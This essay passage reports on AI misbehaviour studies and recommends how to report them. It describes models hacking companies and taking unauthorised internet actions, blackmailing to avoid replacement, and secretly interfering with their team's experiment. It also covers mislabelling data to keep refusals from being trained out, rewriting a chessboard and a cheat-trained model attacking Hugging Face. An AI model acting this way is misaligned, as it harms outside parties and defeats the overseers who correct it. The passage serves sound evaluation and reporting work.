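These findings support the demonstrations in which models broke rules to finish a task, such as o3 rewriting the chessboard. They also support the blackmail study's finding that a model may choose harm when the alternative is failure. They don't support the study's more dramatic finding, that a model may act to prevent its own replacement, or the claim that models covertly pursue their own goals. But they aren't strong evidence against those claims, because nobody had threatened to replace these models, and an exercise that asks a model to attack computers gives it little reason to conceal an attack.

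The incidents also make it less reassuring to compare a model to an actor, because the damage was real regardless of how Mythos 5 interpreted its surroundings.

How common such behaviour is depends heavily on what one counts. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of about 141,000 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 23,500. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither set of figures estimates how often Claude attacks anyone in ordinary use. Many of the 141,000 runs gave the model no similar temptation. In the simulation, another AI was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and in every harmful run the model had said, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

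Some observers suspected a different motive for the disclosures. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether they reflected real worry or were marketing, since a story about a model that can hack companies also advertises its skill. Anthropic has an interest in how people see these events, but it released the full Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. The finding of no concealment covers only these four incidents. In a separate case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

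### Reporting that would mislead less

Readers of a risk demonstration need to know how the researchers arrived at the scenario. Suppose a team writes 50 scenarios, and a model resorts to blackmail in 90% of runs in each of three scenarios and never in the others. The average rate across all 50 is 5.4%, but researchers who described only those three could report 90% without saying anything false. Reporting all 50 would show both that the behaviour exists and how unusual the conditions have to be.

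Lynch and colleagues' 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study comes closer to this standard. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. The researchers list the models they used to develop the scenario, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warn that other models might fail in versions they did not find. They also give error bars, which matter with so few runs. A model that secretly interfered 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

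Another of their experiments had a good control. Models read transcripts and had to label whether an AI had complied with an operator's instruction. The AI had refused in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. The figure was 3% when the prompt said that the opposite label would be used this way. The transcripts were the same, so carelessness can't explain the difference, which very probably came from the stated consequence of the label.

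Reports of dangerous behaviour should also include the scenarios that failed to produce it. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, none of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. A reader who saw only the second result would badly misjudge the models that people use.

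Full transcripts let outsiders check whether a researcher supplied the crucial idea, as one did in the TaskRabbit story. Lynch and colleagues published all of theirs. But later models may learn about a published scenario in training, which spoils it as a test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose initial training predated the blackmail study. Researchers could also publish most of their scenarios and keep a few back to test future models.

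*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* suggests measuring how long it takes people to get a model to misbehave. If skilled testers need a month to find a blackmail scenario for one model and an afternoon for another, a company may learn more from that difference than from knowing that both models blackmail in 96% of trials.

Many people will see only one sentence about a study, so researchers should put the main condition in the same sentence as the rate. For the blackmail study, that sentence could have been "Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one invented scenario that left it almost no other way to avoid replacement."
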